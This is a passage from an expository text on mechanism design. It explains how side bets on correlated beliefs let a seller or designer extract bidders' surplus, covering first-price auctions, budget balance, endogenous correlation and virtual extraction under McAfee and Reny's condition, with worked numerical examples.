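|---|---|---|
| 0 | .4, .4, .2 | 0 |
| 10 | .4, .2, .4 | 4 |
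| 20 | .2, .4, .4 | 8 |
| 30 | .2, .2, .6 | 16 |

The two middle beliefs sum to (.6, .6, .8), and so do the two outer ones. Under any single fee, the two middle types' expected payments therefore have the same total as the two outer types'. But the middle rents sum to 12 and the outer rents to 16, so no single fee can extract all four rents.

In the triangle of beliefs, however, these four points are the corners of a parallelogram. None is a mixture of the others, and the construction from the previous section gives a menu. Each contract lists what the bidder pays when the rival's value is 0, 10 and 20:

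| Contract | Value 0 expects to pay | Value 10 expects to pay | Value 20 expects to pay | Value 30 expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For value 0: (−8, −8, 32) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| For value 10: (−44, 76, 16) | 16 | 4 | 28 | 16 |
| For value 20: (56, −24, 16) | 16 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| For value 30: a flat 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Under its own contract, each type pays exactly its rent in expectation, and no other contract costs it less. The contract can now depend on the bidder's own report because the seller requires truthful reporting only to be a Bayesian equilibrium. It is no longer a dominant strategy, since if the rival always reported 10, bidders of every type would want the contract that pays 24 when the rival reports 10.

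With these values, the seller could restore full extraction in dominant strategies by adjusting the auction itself. Suppose the rival wins all ties. A bidder with value 30 who beats a rival with value 20 would normally pay 20, but any price between 20 and 30 keeps truthful bidding dominant, because no bidder has a value in between. At a price of 26 2/3, the top type's rent falls from 16 to 12. The middle rents and the outer rents now both sum to 12, and a single fee schedule, charging −16, 4 or 24 depending on the rival's bid, extracts the full surplus. Fu and colleagues state without proof that two dominant-strategy auctions with the same winners can differ only by a payment that depends on the other bids. This is true when values fill an interval, but when values lie on a grid, the prices can also vary somewhat.

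The slack does not help in general. Consider a bidder whose lowest value is above every value the rivals can have, so that efficiency requires always selling to this bidder. Since the bidder gets the object whatever they report, they would pick the report with the lowest price, given the rivals' reports. Honesty can be dominant only if the price is the same for every report the bidder can make. The seller then has a single price schedule based on the rivals' reports, and full extraction requires each type's expected price to equal its value. If the types' beliefs are linearly dependent, their expected prices obey the same linear relation, so full extraction is impossible when the values violate it. A seller who wants to guarantee full extraction in dominant strategies for all possible values therefore needs the beliefs to have full rank.

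When full rank does hold, the seller loses no expected revenue by requiring dominant strategies. Kushnir shows that any Bayesian mechanism then has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives every type of every agent the same expected utility and creates at least as much social surplus. For a single object, the seller can run a second-price auction and use the equation above to solve for a fee whose expected value for each type equals that type's rent in the auction minus its utility in the Bayesian mechanism.

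### First-price auctions with side bets

In a *first-price* auction, the winner pays their own bid. A bidder who bids their true value therefore earns nothing, which leaves the seller no rent to extract. But bidders shade their bids, bidding below their value to keep some profit. Side bets can prevent this, and here the bet depends on the bidder's own bid as well as the rival's.

Nishimura designs such bets for the same five values. A bidder who bids 20, for example, receives 26, 18 or 3 if the rival bids 0, 10 or 20, and pays 13 or 39 if the rival bids 30 or 40. Someone whose value really is 20 breaks even, since .4 × 3 + .15 × (26 + 18 − 13 − 39) = 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Someone with value 40 thinks a high rival much more likely and expects to lose 10.5. The bidder with value 40 faces these choices:

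| Bid | Expected gain in the auction | Expected gain on the side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 5.25 | −6.75 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | −10.5 | −3 |
| 10 | 6.75 | −9 | −2.25 |
| 0 | 3 | −9 | −6 |

Truthful bidding is also best for the other four types. The smallest loss from an untruthful bid is .25, which occurs when a bidder with value 10 bids 0 or a bidder with value 30 bids 20.

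Unlike in the general construction, some bets in this schedule are favorable to other types. The bet that comes with a bid of 40 is worth 8 to a bidder with value 30, but bidding 40 would lose this bidder 9.25 in the auction, probably by winning the object for more than it is worth. Because bidding above value is already unprofitable in the auction, the side bets only have to outweigh the gains from bidding too little.

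### Side bets as scoring rules

Nishimura describes side bets of this kind as a proper scoring rule under which each bidder breaks even. A bid of 20 amounts to a claim to hold the beliefs of someone with value 20, and the rival's bid then tests those beliefs. Break-even is the hard part, as the *spherical* scoring rule that McLean and Postlewaite use makes clear. It pays a bidder the probability that their reported type assigned to the state that occurs, divided by the length of the reported type's belief, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. If type t reports type s, the expected reward is

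π(t)·π(s) / length of π(s),

which equals the length of π(t) times the cosine of the angle between the two beliefs. The reward is highest when the angle is zero, and two different beliefs never point in the same direction, because both add up to one. Honesty is therefore strictly best as long as no two types share a belief.

In the five-value auction, every type's belief has length .5, because .4² + 4 × .15² = .25. The rule pays .8 if the rival's value matches the reported one and .3 if it does not. An honest bidder expects .5 whatever their type, so the seller can subtract .5 from every reward without changing anyone's incentives. This leaves a bet that pays the bidder .3 for a match and costs .2 otherwise. An honest bidder breaks even on average, while a liar expects to lose .125.

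Multiplied by 60, this bet pays 18 if the two bids match and costs 12 otherwise, so a bidder who lies loses 7.5 on average. That equals the largest possible gain from shading in the first-price auction, which a bidder with value 40 gets by bidding 20. Adding the bet therefore makes truthful bidding an equilibrium, and slightly higher stakes would make bidders strictly prefer it.

It has an obvious weakness, since two bidders who always bid 0 would each collect 18 in every auction. There are infinitely many break-even schedules, and Nishimura picked one in which truthful bidding is the only strategy left once bidders repeatedly rule out any strategy that is sure to do worse than another.

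Usually, however, the beliefs differ in length, so the seller has to subtract a different amount for each report, which can destroy the incentive to be honest. With the previous section's beliefs of .2, .5 and .8, the middle type's reward is .707 in both states. Subtracting .707 leaves zero in both states, so there is no bet to deter the other two types from claiming to be the middle type.

### Values that depend on what others know

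When people bid for an oil field, each bidder's value depends partly on what the others know, for example from their geological surveys. Such values are called *interdependent*. For this setting, Crémer and McLean's 1985 paper uses what they call an "ex post Nash" equilibrium, in which no bidder would regret an honest report even after learning all the other reports, provided those reports were honest.

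Suppose each bidder's type is 20 or 80, with the same correlation as in Myerson's example, and the object is worth a bidder's own type plus half the rival's. It is worth 30 to each if both are low and 120 to each if both are high. If the types differ, it is worth 90 to the high bidder and 60 to the low one. The seller gives it to the bidder with the higher type, breaking ties by a coin toss, and charges the winner what it would be worth if the winner's type equaled the rival's. A high bidder who beats a low one pays 30 and gains 60. In a tie, the winner pays the full value. A high type has a 1/3 chance of facing a low rival, so its expected rent is 20, and the low type's rent is zero.

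The seller again takes the rent with a fee that depends only on the rival's report. Each bidder receives 20 if the rival reports low and pays 40 if the rival reports high. The expected fee is 2/3 × 40 − 1/3 × 20 = 20 for the high type and zero for the low type. On average, the auction raises 60 and the fees raise 20, which together equal the full surplus of 80.

Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy here. If the rival is low but reports high, a high bidder who reports truthfully wins half the time and pays 120 for an object worth 90, and would have done better by reporting low. With private values, the rival's information does not affect the object's value to the bidder, so ex post equilibrium and dominant strategies coincide.

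The extra generality requires extra assumptions. According to McLean and Postlewaite, Crémer and McLean order each agent's types so that values rise with them, and assume *single crossing*, which means here that raising a bidder's type increases that bidder's own value at least as much as anyone else's. Without single crossing, an efficient seller may be unable to get honest reports. Suppose a bidder's type is 1 or 3, and the object is worth 1 or 3 to that bidder but 0 or 4 to the rival. An efficient seller gives it to the bidder only when the type is 1. Let p be the extra amount the bidder pays for reporting 1 instead of 3. Type 1 will report honestly only if p is at most 1, and type 3 only if p is at least 3. A fee based only on the rival's report doesn't help, because it is the same whichever type the bidder reports.

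In *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, Goyal and Narayanan (2021) credit Eric Maskin with showing that the Vickrey auction can fail in this way. They prove that when each bidder's value is a convex, strictly increasing function of their own type, a rule for assigning the object is compatible with ex post honesty if and only if each bidder's chance of winning never falls as their type rises.

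Single crossing and full rank together are enough for full extraction even when the seller has several identical objects. The lecture notes *Multiunit Auctions & Cremer-McLean Mechanism* give a short proof using the same method as above for one object. The seller runs the generalized Vickrey auction, calculates each type's rent and solves the linear equations for a fee that depends on the other bidders' reports. The notes add that single crossing is unnecessary with private values.

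### An object worth the same to everyone

In a *common-value* auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. McMillan, Reny and McAfee (1989) study this case in *Extracting the Surplus in the Common-Value Auction*. Since the total surplus is the same whoever gets the object, the seller can choose the buyer in advance and ask the other bidders only for information that helps set the price.

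Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 90. Two people each receive a good or bad signal about it. Each signal is correct with probability 2/3, and the two errors are independent. Someone with a good signal expects the asset to be worth 60 and thinks the other person's signal is good with probability 5/9. Someone with a bad signal expects it to be worth 30 and puts that probability at 4/9.

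The seller offers the asset to the first person at a price that depends on the second person's report. Let x be the price after a good report and y the price after a bad one. Full extraction requires

5x/9 + 4y/9 = 60 and 4x/9 + 5y/9 = 30,

and the solution is x = 180 and y = −90. The buyer pays 180 for an asset worth at most 90 if the other report is good, and receives 90 along with the asset if it is bad. Either type expects to break even, and the seller collects 45 on average, which is the asset's full expected value. The second person neither pays nor receives anything and so has no reason to lie, although no reason to tell the truth either. With a fixed price the seller would earn only 30, either by charging 30 and always selling or by charging 60 and selling half the time.

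## Other uses of the same bets: efficiency, balanced budgets and created correlation

The same construction works when the designer has goals other than revenue, because large enough side bets can outweigh the gain from lying under any rule for choosing an outcome.

Suppose a charity wants to give the object to whichever of Myerson's two correlated bidders values it less, with a coin toss for ties. A high type who claims to be low raises their chance of winning from 1/3 to 5/6, which is worth 50 to them. If the two values were independent, no payments could make this rule work, because claiming to be low would raise either type's chance of winning by 1/2. That is worth 5 to a low type and 50 to a high type, so any charge that deterred the high type from claiming to be low would deter the low type too. With correlated values, the charity can attach a bet to every low report that pays the bidder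 50 if the rival is low and charges them 100 if the rival is high. A low type breaks even on this bet on average, while a high type who lies loses 50 on average, which cancels the gain from lying.

Nobody pays anything on average, so the low type keeps an expected 6 2/3 and the high type 33 1/3. The charity could divide these gains differently, because convex independence lets a designer set each type's expected payment to any amount under any allocation rule. A designer who can leave rents to the agents needs only a weaker condition, since a scoring rule with large enough stakes makes truthful reporting optimal whenever no two types share a belief.

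### Who takes the other side of the bets

In every scheme so far, the designer takes the other side of the agents' bets. She can break even on average by paying each agent in advance what she expects to collect from them, but she may still end up with a surplus or a deficit in any particular case. Kosenok and Severinov (2008), in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*, point out that a mechanism may be a constitution or a code of conduct whose designers are long gone, leaving nobody to absorb the difference. They therefore require *ex post budget balance*, which means that the agents' payments must add up to zero whatever they report.

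If the agents bet with each other, the payments balance, but an agent can gain by lying. In Myerson's example, a bidder who reports low receives 15 if the other reports low and pays 30 if the other reports high. Suppose each bidder takes the other side of the other's bet. If both report low, the two bets cancel. If only one reports low, that bidder pays the other 30. A low type then expects to lose 10 by being honest and to receive 20 by claiming to be high. Kosenok and Severinov call this rigging the lottery, because the person who collects on a bet can influence its outcome.

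No other bet between two agents does any better. Let x be what agent 1 receives from agent 2, as a function of both reports. Suppose agent 1 ignores their own type and reports at random, with the same overall frequencies as the true types, while agent 2 stays honest. The two reports are then independent. If honesty is best for agent 1, the average of x under honesty must be at least its average under independent reports. Agent 2 pays x, so by the same reasoning, if honesty is best for agent 2, the average under honesty must be at most the average under independent reports. The two averages are therefore equal, and neither agent loses by reporting at random. That can only happen if every report is as good as the truth for every type, so the bet doesn't punish any lie. *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument for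 decisions made without money.

A third agent's report can reveal who lied, but not always. Suppose each of three agents is high or low, and the four combinations with an odd number of high types each have probability 3/16, while the other four each have probability 1/16. If one agent always lies, every odd combination is reported as an even one and every even combination as an odd one, so the designer sees too many even ones. But the distribution of reports is the same whichever agent lies. To deter all three, she would have to make each of them expect a loss under that distribution, which is impossible if the payments add up to zero.

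Kosenok and Severinov's *Identifiability* condition rules out such cases. Let p be the common prior over all the agents' types. The condition requires that, for every other distribution of reports q, some agent i reports some type t with positive probability, and the others' reports, given that i reports t, do not follow any weighted average of i's possible beliefs. If i were the only liar, the others' honest reports would follow such an average, weighted by how likely each of i's true types is when i reports t. When they don't, a lone lie by i cannot explain the pattern, and the designer can safely pay the liar's fine to i.

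Here is a case where it works. Agents 1 and 2 each independently have a high or low type with equal probability. Agent 3 is high with probability 1/2 if the other two match, 3/4 if only agent 1 is high, and 1/4 if only agent 2 is high. Agents 1 and 2 bet 40 on agent 3's report whenever their own reports match. If both report low, agent 1 pays agent 2 when agent 3 reports high, and agent 2 pays agent 1 when agent 3 reports low. If both report high, the payments are reversed.

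For honest agents this is an even bet. If a high agent 1 claims to be low, the bet takes place half the time, when agent 2 is low. Agent 3 is then high with probability 3/4, so agent 1 expects to lose 20, or 10 overall. Every other lie by agent 1 or agent 2 also costs the liar 10 on average. Their lies shift agent 3's probabilities in opposite directions, so the honest agent receives what the liar loses.

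Agent 3's own bet is with agent 1, depends on agent 2's report, and takes place only if agent 1 reports low:

| Agent 3 reports | If agent 2 reports low | If agent 2 reports high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Agent 3 pays agent 1 60 | Agent 1 pays agent 3 40 |
| High | Agent 1 pays agent 3 20 | Agent 3 pays agent 1 40 |

Agent 3 breaks even by being honest and loses 10 by lying. Agent 1 breaks even on this bet whether it is honest or lies, so the bet gives it no new reason to lie. All the money stays among the three agents, and larger stakes would outweigh any temptation to lie that a decision rule might create.

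Kosenok and Severinov prove that if Identifiability holds, along with convex independence for every agent, then any decision rule with a nonnegative expected surplus has a mechanism that balances the budget in every case and satisfies interim participation. The designer can also divide the expected surplus among the agents and their types in any way that leaves no type with a negative share. Conversely, if either condition fails, there are preferences for which no such mechanism is efficient. The designer cannot detect some lies if convex independence fails. If Identifiability fails, she cannot punish every lie using only transfers among the agents. She would then have to reward honesty, and the rewards can exceed the whole surplus.

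With two agents, Identifiability holds only if their types are independent, in which case convex independence fails. With three or more agents, Identifiability holds for almost all priors, except when there are exactly three agents with two types each, where it holds for 87.5% of priors. Convex independence also holds for almost all priors if no agent has more types than there are combinations of the other agents' types. In an earlier version of the paper, *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (2002), Kosenok and Severinov add that an agent who designs the mechanism already knowing their own type can generically take the whole surplus, as an outsider could.

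### Balanced budgets when nobody can walk away

Interim participation forces the bets to break even for every type. *Correlation, independence, and Bayesian incentives* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2003) drops this requirement, which simplifies the construction. At least three agents are arranged in a circle. Each agent receives the logarithm of the probability that their reported type assigned to the reports of everyone except one neighbor, and that neighbor pays. This scoring rule rewards honesty, and the neighbor cannot manipulate the score because it leaves out the neighbor's report. Each agent has one such arrangement with each neighbor.

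For almost all priors, this makes honesty strictly best. The planner then multiplies the payments until they outweigh any gain from influencing the decision. All she needs to know about preferences is an upper bound on what anyone would pay to change the decision.

Independence can help a planner who wants an efficient decision and a balanced budget. She can start with Vickrey-style payments, which make honesty a dominant strategy but usually leave a deficit or a surplus. She then has to share this out among the agents without giving them new reasons to lie. D'Aspremont and colleagues show that she can always do so if at least two agents have types independent of each other, or if one agent has no private information and can absorb the difference. Implementing every possible rule, including those that go against the agents' interests, also requires that no two types of any agent have the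 same beliefs about the other agents' types. With three or more agents, priors that prevent an efficient rule from being implemented with a balanced budget are rare, but d'Aspremont and colleagues construct one with three agents who have four types each.

### Correlation that the seller creates

Krähmer (2011), in *Auction design with endogenously correlated buyer types*, studies a seller who can create correlation between buyers' values through an investment that the buyers cannot see. For example, a builder may or may not use better materials.

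Suppose two buyers each value a house at 10 or 100. If the builder spends nothing extra, each buyer has the high value with probability 1/4, and if the builder spends 15, each has it with probability 3/4. The two values are independent in either case, so if buyers knew what the builder had done, they would keep their rents. If the builder instead tosses a fair coin to decide whether to spend the 15 and keeps the result secret, each buyer's value is evidence about the coin toss, and so about the other buyer's value. A high-value buyer thinks the other's value is high with probability 5/8, and a low-value buyer thinks so with probability 3/8. Because these beliefs differ, side bets can extract the buyers' rents.

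The builder also has to be willing to leave the choice to a coin, which means earning the same either way. Selling to a highest bidder at full value would earn 79.4 after spending the 15 and only 49.4 without spending it. Here the bets do a second job, because the builder knows how the coin landed and the buyers don't. Let a buyer who reports low receive 30 if the other is low and pay 50 if the other is high. Let a buyer who reports high receive 60 if the other is high and pay 100 if the other is low. Both bets are fair to honest buyers and costly to liars, but not fair from the builder's point of view:

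| Builder's expected income | Spends nothing | Spends 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at full value, less the spending | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| Bets on low reports | −15 | 15 |
| Bets on high reports | 30 | −30 |
| Total | 64.4 | 64.4 |

The total is the average surplus over the two outcomes of the coin toss. A builder who spends the 15 with a probability close to one would earn close to 79.4, the most anyone could earn even if the buyers' values were public. However, the buyers' beliefs would then be close together and the bets would be very large.

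Krähmer proves that this always works with two investments and two values. With more values, two investments are never enough to keep the buyers' beliefs convexly independent, so the seller needs more. Krähmer's general proof assumes that there are no more investments than values, and that each investment has its own value that is the strongest evidence for it.

In Krähmer (2018), *Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design With Information Disclosure*, the seller randomizes over what buyers learn instead of over the product. A car dealer, for example, might secretly vary the tires on a test drive, so that a buyer cannot tell whether a smooth ride is due to the car or the tires. A stripped-down version shows the logic. A product is worth 10 or 100 to a buyer with equal probability, and the buyer learns about it only from a colored light. The seller secretly picks one of three codes at random:

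| Code | Light if the value is 100 | Light if the value is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Blue |
| 2 | Blue | Red |
| 3 | Red | Green |

The seller asks which color the buyer saw, decodes the value and charges exactly that much. A buyer who saw red knows that the code is 2 or 3. By claiming green, the buyer would get a product worth 100 for 10 under code 3, but would be caught half the time because green is impossible under code 2. A penalty of 90, which honest buyers never pay, is enough to cancel the gain, and claiming blue is even worse for the buyer.

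With several buyers, nobody needs to know which code is in use, since the seller can check the buyers' reports against each other. *Private Information Design* (2025) reaches a similar result by randomizing between just two fully informative signals, and does not require the buyer's utility to be linear in money. Krähmer's result needs an extra condition if the value also depends on something the buyer knew beforehand, such as how many friends live near a house. The seller then has to extract that information too, which requires it to be correlated with what the seller can reveal, in a way that satisfies a full-rank condition like Riordan and Sappington's.

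### Payoffs as evidence, and agents who spy

When values are interdependent, a bidder's payoff from the allocation is evidence about what the other bidders knew. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, notes that earlier impossibility results for efficient design with independent signals assumed that agents could not observe these payoffs. If they can, an efficient two-stage mechanism exists. The agents first report their signals, and after the allocation, but before the final payments, they report their payoffs from it. A companion paper, Mezzetti (2007), gives conditions under which a seller can use two-stage mechanisms to extract all or almost all of the surplus even though the signals are independent.

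In the earlier example, two bidders have types of 20 or 80, and each values the object at their own type plus half the rival's. Suppose now that the types are independent and equally likely. The bidder with the higher type wins, with a coin toss for ties, and pays the full value implied by the reports. A high type who claims to be low wins with probability 1/4 and pays 30 for something worth 90, an average gain of 15. But with probability 3/4 the rival wins and finds the object worth 30 more than the reports implied. Fining the loser 20 when the winner reports this extra value cancels the gain. The winner's own payment doesn't depend on what they say about their payoff, so they have no reason to lie about it, though no strict reason to tell the truth either. With private values, these payoff reports would be useless because the winner's payoff would not depend on the loser's type.

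Bidders can also gather more information, and the bets give them a reason to. Suppose one of Myerson's correlated bidders could find out the other's report in advance. A low type would take the side bet only when the rival was low, and collect 15. A high type would claim to be low whenever the rival was low, gaining 15 from the bet and 45 from the half chance of buying for 10. Averaged over both types, the bidder would gain 15, so spying would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. Larger bets would increase the gain.

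Obara (2003), in *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions*, analyzes this problem in general. Agents choose hidden actions, such as studying the object or stealing a rival's information, before they learn their types. Each type's belief after the intended action must now lie outside the convex hull of the beliefs produced by all other combinations of type and action. Each extra action adds deviations that the bet has to deter. If there are n agents with equally many types and K actions each, the condition holds for almost all information structures only when K is at most n − 1. With two agents, K must be 1, so neither has a choice of action.

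Obara also shows that, for almost all information structures, the seller can still get nearly all of the maximum surplus if the agents choose their actions at random and report the action they took along with their type. The actions then become part of their types, and she can extract the full surplus from any mix that gives every action some probability. That mix can be as close as she likes to the efficient actions.

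### Correlated types without money

Without payments, correlation can leave the designer worse off. Kattwinkel and colleagues consider a principal who chooses between two options, L and R. One agent always wants L, the other always wants R, and each has private information about which is better for the principal. A manager dividing a fixed budget between two department heads faces this problem.

In their example each agent's type is 1 or −1, equally likely. For the principal, L is worth 1 if the types match and −1 if they differ, and R is worth 0. If the types are independent, she can choose L when the reports match. Whatever either agent says, the chance of a match is 1/2, so neither has a reason to lie, and she earns 1/2 on average. If the types are instead slightly more likely to differ than to match, the agent who wants L thinks the other's type is probably the opposite of their own,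 and so misreports to produce a match.

As with two agents who bet against each other, a higher probability of L is a gain to one agent and an equal loss to the other. By the same argument, every type must expect the same probability of L as every other type, whatever it reports. If the beliefs have full rank, this requires the probability to be the same for every pair of reports. The principal therefore cannot use the reports, and does no better than choosing the option she preferred before hearing them. With money, she could make both agents expect a loss from lying and keep what they lose.

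Correlation without full rank is less damaging. For example, if both agents' types are noisy signals of a common condition that takes only a few values, the beliefs may satisfy enough linear relations for some useful rules to still work. But all of those rules would also work with independent types, so correlation never makes additional rules possible.

This depends on the agents' interests being directly opposed. Sato and Shirakawa (2025), in *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, study a designer who wants as many people as possible to accept a good, such as a vaccine. Each person has private evidence about whether the good is valuable and wants it only if it is. Because other people's evidence is useful to each recipient, the designer can use it to screen people even without payments. In an example with two people whose beliefs that the good is valuable are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the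 best rule never gives it to anyone with a belief below 3/8. Someone with a belief between 3/8 and 3/4 gets it if the other's belief is at least 1/4, and someone with a belief above 3/4 gets it if the two beliefs add up to at least 1.

The designer would like everyone to take the good, so excluding pessimists is a loss. But a pessimist would accept only an offer that applies when the other person is very confident, and that offer would also tempt optimists, who would then take the good less often. Charges can solve this problem even if they are pure waste, like time in a queue. A charge that applies only when the other person is confident burdens an optimist more on average than a pessimist, which is how a side bet works. With such charges, the best rule excludes almost nobody. If the designer can also pay people, she can always give the good to everyone and still break even on average.

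## Infinitely many types: taking almost all of the rent

The finite construction multiplies each type t's side bet z(t) by the largest of the ratios (v(s) − v(t)) / (π(s)·z(t)) over all other types s. If types fill an interval, there are infinitely many ratios and possibly no largest one. As s approaches t, the extra rent in the numerator and the loss on the bet in the denominator both shrink to zero. If the loss shrinks faster, the ratio grows without limit.

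Suppose a shop sells a product for 50. A buyer's type t can be any number between 0 and 1, and the buyer values the product at 100t. The buyer's rent is 100t − 50 if t is above 1/2, and zero otherwise. Two reviewers will try the product later, and the buyer thinks each will recommend it with probability t, independently of the other. The shop can charge buyers an entry fee that depends on the number of recommendations.

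A side bet that suits type t is to pay (1 − t)² if both reviewers recommend the product, pay t² if neither does, and receive t(1 − t) if only one does. Another type s expects to pay

s²(1 − t)² − 2s(1 − s)t(1 − t) + (1 − s)²t² = (s − t)².

The bet is fair to type t and loses money on average for every other type. This expected loss grows with the square of the distance between the types, while rents above 1/2 grow in proportion to the distance. For t = 1/2 and a slightly higher type s, the ratio of rent to expected loss is 100/(s − 1/2), which grows without bound as s approaches 1/2.

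If values could only be whole numbers, the largest ratio would be 10,000. The buyer with value 50 would then have to bet 2,500 on whether the reviewers agree, although nobody's rent is above 50. If values could be any multiple of 0.01, the bet would be 250,000. Full extraction is possible on each of these grids, but the bets grow without limit as the grid gets finer.

With a continuum of values, the seller cannot extract all of the rent. The expected cost of any contract here is a quadratic function of the buyer's type. The contract for type 1/2 must have an expected cost of zero for that type and cannot have a negative expected cost for any other, since no rent is negative. Its cost curve is therefore flat at type 1/2, where it reaches its minimum of zero. Rents rise at a steady rate from the same point, so buyers with values just above 50 can take this contract and keep some of their rent.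 Adding contracts to the menu cannot help, because the menu must include this one.

The shop can still take almost all of the rent. Suppose it offers each type t the contract v(t) + 2,500z(t). A buyer who takes the contract of a type lower by d saves at most 100d in rent and loses 2,500d² on the bet. The difference is at most 1, reached at d = .02, so no buyer keeps more than 1. The shop can bring this amount as close to zero as it likes by making the bets larger. A designer who can do this for any profile of rents achieves *virtual extraction*.

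The shop doesn't need infinitely many contracts either. Suppose it writes contracts only for the 101 whole-number values from 0 to 100. Every buyer is within half a unit of one of these values, and the contract for that value costs at most .5625 more than the buyer's own rent. If the shop lowers every charge by .6, all buyers are willing to enter and none keeps more than 1.6. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* proves by the same method that whenever virtual extraction is possible, a finite menu can achieve it.

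### McAfee and Reny's theorem

McAfee and Reny let types fill the interval from 0 to 1 and let rents be any continuous function of the type. The state can also vary continuously. The designer offers finitely many charges, each depending on the state, and the agent picks the one with the lowest expected cost. They prove that she can bring the agent's expected payment within any margin of any such rent function if and only if the following condition holds:

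If a weighted average of types' beliefs equals π(t), then all the weight is on type t.

*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* calls this condition *probabilistic independence*. With finitely many types it is the same as convex independence, but here the average can spread its weight over infinitely many types. The buyers in the shop satisfy the condition. If a mixture of types has the same average belief as type t, it must give the same probability that any one reviewer recommends, so its average type is t. It must also give the same probability that two reviewers both recommend, so the average of its squared types is t². The average of squares exceeds the square of the average unless all the types in the mixture are equal, so the mixture must put all its weight on t.

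McAfee and Reny show that the condition is necessary by applying the averaging argument from the finite case. They give each type s a rent of (s − t)², which is zero for type t and positive for every other type. If type t's belief were a mixture of other types' beliefs, those types would pay almost nothing on average, even though their average rent is positive.

The harder direction uses U-shaped cost curves. Suppose that for each type t the designer can find a contract whose expected cost is never negative, close to zero for type t, and at least 1 for every type more than a small distance from t. She picks many closely spaced types. For each one, she scales up the contract until its expected cost to distant types exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest rents, then adds a flat charge equal to the chosen type's rent. Agents choose the cheapest contract, so each type's expected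 payment is the minimum of these curves at that type. This minimum stays close to the rent curve if the U-shaped curves are narrow and their bottoms are close together. McAfee and Reny state this as a general theorem about approximating continuous functions, in the tradition of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem.

It remains to show that probabilistic independence guarantees a U for every type. Suppose type t has none. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives positive and negative weights on types such that every contract has an average cost of zero and every U-shaped curve has an average of at least zero. Because every contract averages zero, the positively weighted types must have the same average belief as the negatively weighted ones. The negative weight cannot all be on type t, because t's belief would then be a mixture of other types' beliefs. So some of it lies away from t. A U-shaped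 curve can be arbitrarily high there and no higher than 1 elsewhere, which makes its average negative, a contradiction.

McAfee and Reny also give conditions that are easier to check. One is that each type considers some state more likely than any other type does. They also show that having infinitely many states is not enough. In their example, the state s lies between 0 and 1, and type t assigns it the density 1 + (2s − 1)t. Higher types consider high states relatively more likely, a common assumption in auction theory known as *affiliation*. But type t's belief is a mixture of type 1's belief, with weight t, and type 0's belief, with weight 1 − t. Every contract's expected cost is therefore a straight line in t, so menus can only produce concave payment curves.

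With these beliefs and types spread evenly, a shop that wanted every buyer to enter would earn nothing from entry charges, although the average rent is 12.5. The expected charge is a concave function of the buyer's type, so its average is at most its value at the middle type. That value cannot be positive, because the middle type's rent is zero.

McAfee and Reny apply the theorem to a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. Myerson's Nobel lecture gave an example with independent values in which no honest plan completes every worthwhile trade. If the values are correlated and satisfy the condition on both sides, a middleman can complete every such trade and leave the traders almost no rent. Whenever the buyer's value is higher, the middleman pays the seller the buyer's value and charges the buyer the seller's value. Each trader then receives the entire gain from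 the trade and has no reason to lie, while the middleman loses an amount equal to that gain. He can recover almost the whole gain from each trader through entry charges, which leaves him with nearly all of it after covering his loss. McAfee and Reny also find conditions on the distribution of values under which an efficient mechanism gives all the gains to the seller.

*The Generic Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Models with Large Type Spaces* (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2017) extends McAfee and Reny's condition to arbitrary type spaces, including the universal type space, in which a type describes a person's beliefs about everyone's values, about everyone's beliefs, and so on.

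### Beliefs that no single bet can separate

In the shop, each type has a bet that is fair to it and loses money for every other type. Full extraction fails only because neighboring types lose so little on that bet. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* shows that under probabilistic independence, some types may have no such bet.

The reason is that a point of a convex set can be extreme without being exposed. A point is *extreme* if it is not a weighted average of other points in the set. It is *exposed* if some straight line, or flat surface in higher dimensions, touches the set only there. Every corner of a polygon is both. In the region enclosed by a running track with straight sides and rounded ends, the point where a straight side meets a curve is extreme but not exposed. It does not lie between any two other points of the region, but the only line that touches the region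 there without cutting through it contains the whole straight side.

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon call a type *detectable* if it has a bet that is fair to it and unfavorable to everyone else. This means that its belief is an exposed point of the convex hull of all beliefs. Probabilistic independence guarantees only that every belief is an extreme point. A designer can extract every profile of rents only if every type is detectable, even if she can offer an infinite menu.

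Their counterexample is a drawing of a curve of beliefs that bends almost all the way around, like a horseshoe whose ends point straight at each other. The straight line between the ends is an edge of the convex hull. The following beliefs over three states have that shape:

- Type t assigns state 1 the probability 4t²(1 − t)².
- Type t assigns state 2 the probability .4 + .2t − t(1 − t)(1 − 2t).
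- State 3 has the remaining probability.

Types 0 and 1 both rule out state 1, and they assign state 2 probabilities of .4 and .6, respectively. Types slightly above 0 assign state 2 a lower probability than type 0 does, and they assign state 1 a tiny probability that grows with the square of t.

Let the rent of type t be 10t. The contract for type 0 must cost it nothing on average and must cost type 1 at least 10 on average. A natural contract charges 30 in state 2 and pays 20 otherwise. Its expected cost is zero for type 0 and exactly 10 for type 1, but types slightly above 0 expect to gain from it because they consider state 2 less likely than type 0 does.

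The designer can add a penalty in state 1 that costs types 0 and 1 nothing. Every contract that is fair to type 0 combines some multiple of the bet on state 2 with some payment in state 1. The multiple must be at least the one above, or type 1 would profit. A type t close to 0 then gains about 50t, counting its rent, while a penalty of M costs it only about 4Mt². However large M is, the gain exceeds this cost for small enough t, so full extraction is impossible.

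### Two bets in sequence

The penalty still recovers almost all of the rent. The table shows what some types gain from type 0's contract, where a type's gain is its rent minus its expected payment. The last column adds a penalty of 625 in state 1.

| Type | Rent | Probability of state 1 | Probability of state 2 | Gain from the bet on state 2 | Gain with the penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
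| 0 | 0 | 0 | .4 | 0 | 0 |
| .01 | .1 | .0004 | .3923 | .49 | .24 |
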